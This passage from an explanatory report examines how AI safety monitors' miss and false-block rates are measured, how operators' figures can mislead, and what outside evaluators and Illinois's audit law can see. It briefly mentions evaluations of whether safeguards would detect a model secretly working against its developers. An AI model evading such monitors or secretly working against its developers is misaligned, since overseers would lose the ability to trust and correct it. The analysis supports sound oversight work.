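The restriction should match the increase in risk. Ratiu and colleagues describe restrictions on vehicles that range from lower speeds, through limits on where they may drive, to grounding the whole fleet. An AI operator could require approvals, withdraw a feature from some customers or shut the system down.

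A severe miss can occur even when a system is within its limit. If an operator's safety case allows for one severe miss per 100 million requests, and that is the true rate, the chance of at least one in the next 50 million is 39%. The chance of three or more is about 1.4%. The operator should investigate every severe miss, but three would be strong evidence that the true rate is higher than the safety case allows.

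OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations based on the failures.

The indicators need monitoring too. Ratiu and colleagues suggest checking for losses that occurred without any earlier warning, which would mean that the leading indicators are inadequate. Another bad sign is a second breach of the same limit before staff have finished analysing the first, because it means the team is falling behind. The researchers have not yet tested these proposals in practice.

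### How the figures mislead

An operator can report fewer misses simply by narrowing the definition of harm. Suppose an audit finds 40 misses, and the operator then decides that only outputs with complete instructions count as harmful. If the next audit finds 12, readers can't tell whether the monitor improved. Reviewers should label the same sample under both definitions, and the operator should publish both results until the new series is long enough to use on its own.

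A definition can also be too narrow from the start. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that used patients' medical costs to estimate how ill they were. Because Black patients in the US have lower costs for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were concerned about bias. An operator that treats refusals as a measure of prevented harm could make a similar mistake, so the table includes outcomes measured outside the system.

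Leaving out difficult cases can make a miss rate misleadingly low. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 seeded tests. The monitor misses 45 of the 900 in English and 60 of the 100 in other languages, for an overall miss rate of 10.5%. If the operator leaves out the other languages because the monitor doesn't officially support them, the published rate is 5%. The operator should report the total number of tests and list every exclusion with its size. Readers who know that 100 results are missing can work out that the overall miss rate is between 4.5% and 14.5%.

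If Monitor A's operator labelled its audit sample with the monitor's own classifier, the audit would find no misses, because the classifier had already scored every allowed request as acceptable. Using a second model trained on the same examples would be only slightly better. People who can't see the classifier's verdict should label at least a random part of the sample, and the operator should publish how often they disagreed with the automated labels.

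Keeping the test prompts secret also helps, because a developer can't train its classifier on prompts it has never seen. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a private version of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Researchers at Google DeepMind write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

Outside investigators may also depend on AI judgements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. They disclosed this, as any evaluator who relies on AI judgements should.

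When a model update changes the traffic, figures from before and after are no longer comparable. Suppose the miss rate on live traffic falls from 10% to 7% after an update to both the model and the monitor. The operator runs both versions of the monitor on the same 1,000 harmful requests, and the old one misses 60 and the new one 70. The new monitor is probably no better, and the live rate probably fell because the harmful requests in the traffic became easier to catch. UL 4600 requires manufacturers to record which version each figure came from and to reconsider their indicators when they update the software.

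Evidence from one system may not apply to another. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal accidents followed. Even without an update, a system's safety can change as conversations grow longer or an agent stores new memories. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore want safety cases to include measurements over time under realistic conditions.

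Staff can also meet one target at the expense of another. Suppose reviewers reach 80% of flagged harmful cases in time and judge 85% of those correctly, so they stop 68%. After their manager sets a target for faster decisions, they reach 95% in time but judge only 65% of those correctly, so the share they stop falls to 62%. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

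Publishing misses and false blocks together, for the same version, period and traffic, lets readers see the most important trade-off. If an operator publishes only one, readers cannot work out the break-even ratio between the two. Vehicle assurance provides a precedent for reporting both. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that a pre-publication version of UL 4600 requires at least the false-negative and false-positive rates as evidence that a vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough.

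### What developers and platforms publish

Anthropic's report on Claude Code's auto mode is the closest published example to this standard. It gives a miss rate, a false-positive rate and the sizes of the two samples. Anthropic's fallback figures for Fable 5 and OpenAI's count of alerts from its internal coding agents include neither error rate.

System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, mostly describe tests. The refusal rates in Anthropic's card for Fable 5, for example, exclude blocks by the separate classifiers. Google's documentation for its Gemini models reports separate assessments of content safety and advanced capabilities, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Such tests can support a decision to release a model, but they can't provide the figures in the table that depend on live traffic.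 Kumari also describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic warned that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

The EU Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but it does not define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia argue that platforms should report precision and catch rate. Otherwise, a platform could report high accuracy while catching almost nothing, or count as errors only the decisions it reversed on appeal.

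Disclosure about AI models may be getting worse. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with low scores for downstream impact. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and covered some companies for the first time, which may explain part of the fall.

Even an alarming number of incidents is hard to interpret without agreed definitions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports a claim by California's attorney general that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI. It would help outsiders judge how serious those 80 were if incidents and near misses were published together with the number of agent runs and the barriers that remained.

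### Would outside auditors see the data?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord that includes a voluntary promise to work with an external auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

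In October, Anthropic began giving such access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions to protect information such as customer data. If Anthropic's risk teams can see its miss audits and near-miss logs, METR should be able to see them too.

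Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, will test safeguards as part of its work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic says it reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators it has not worked with.

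Evaluators' funding is another concern. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, while METR would use its own money. More than 100 researchers have signed a letter that sets minimum conditions for independence. The conditions include that evaluators have no other significant business with the leading AI companies and that no payment depends on what they find.

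OpenAI's first agreements are narrower. On 16 November, it signed up METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will assess misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed, and will get the run's monitoring records. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that secretly worked against its developers. Both could see data on misses, but the initial assessments focus on training and internal use, so they are unlikely to show how often OpenAI wrongly blocks its customers or what harm its misses cause outside the company.

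Critics say the access falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

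The publication terms have improved somewhat. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings from a review that summer, while the public got a broad summary. Under Apollo's new agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

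Illinois's Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual outside audits of AI developers, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. From 2028, companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million must hire independent auditors to check their compliance. They must also publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and use third parties to test whether the safeguards work.

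The auditors will see the measures in the table only if they need them to check compliance. If a developer's framework promises to catch at least 85% of requests in a dangerous category, an auditor can test that, but a developer that promises "appropriate safeguards" may not have to produce a miss rate. Auditors are even less likely to see figures for false blocks, because the law concerns catastrophic risk. The public will get redacted summaries. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the full reports will go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, although Hunton's description suggests the state may also receive a redacted summary.

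TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Standards are starting to appear, and AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 to develop AI auditing, has proposed four levels of assurance. Developers could also make audits less subjective by stating in their frameworks the numerical limits at which they will act. An auditor could then draw a fresh sample from the logs, recalculate the figures and check whether the developer acted when a figure crossed a limit.
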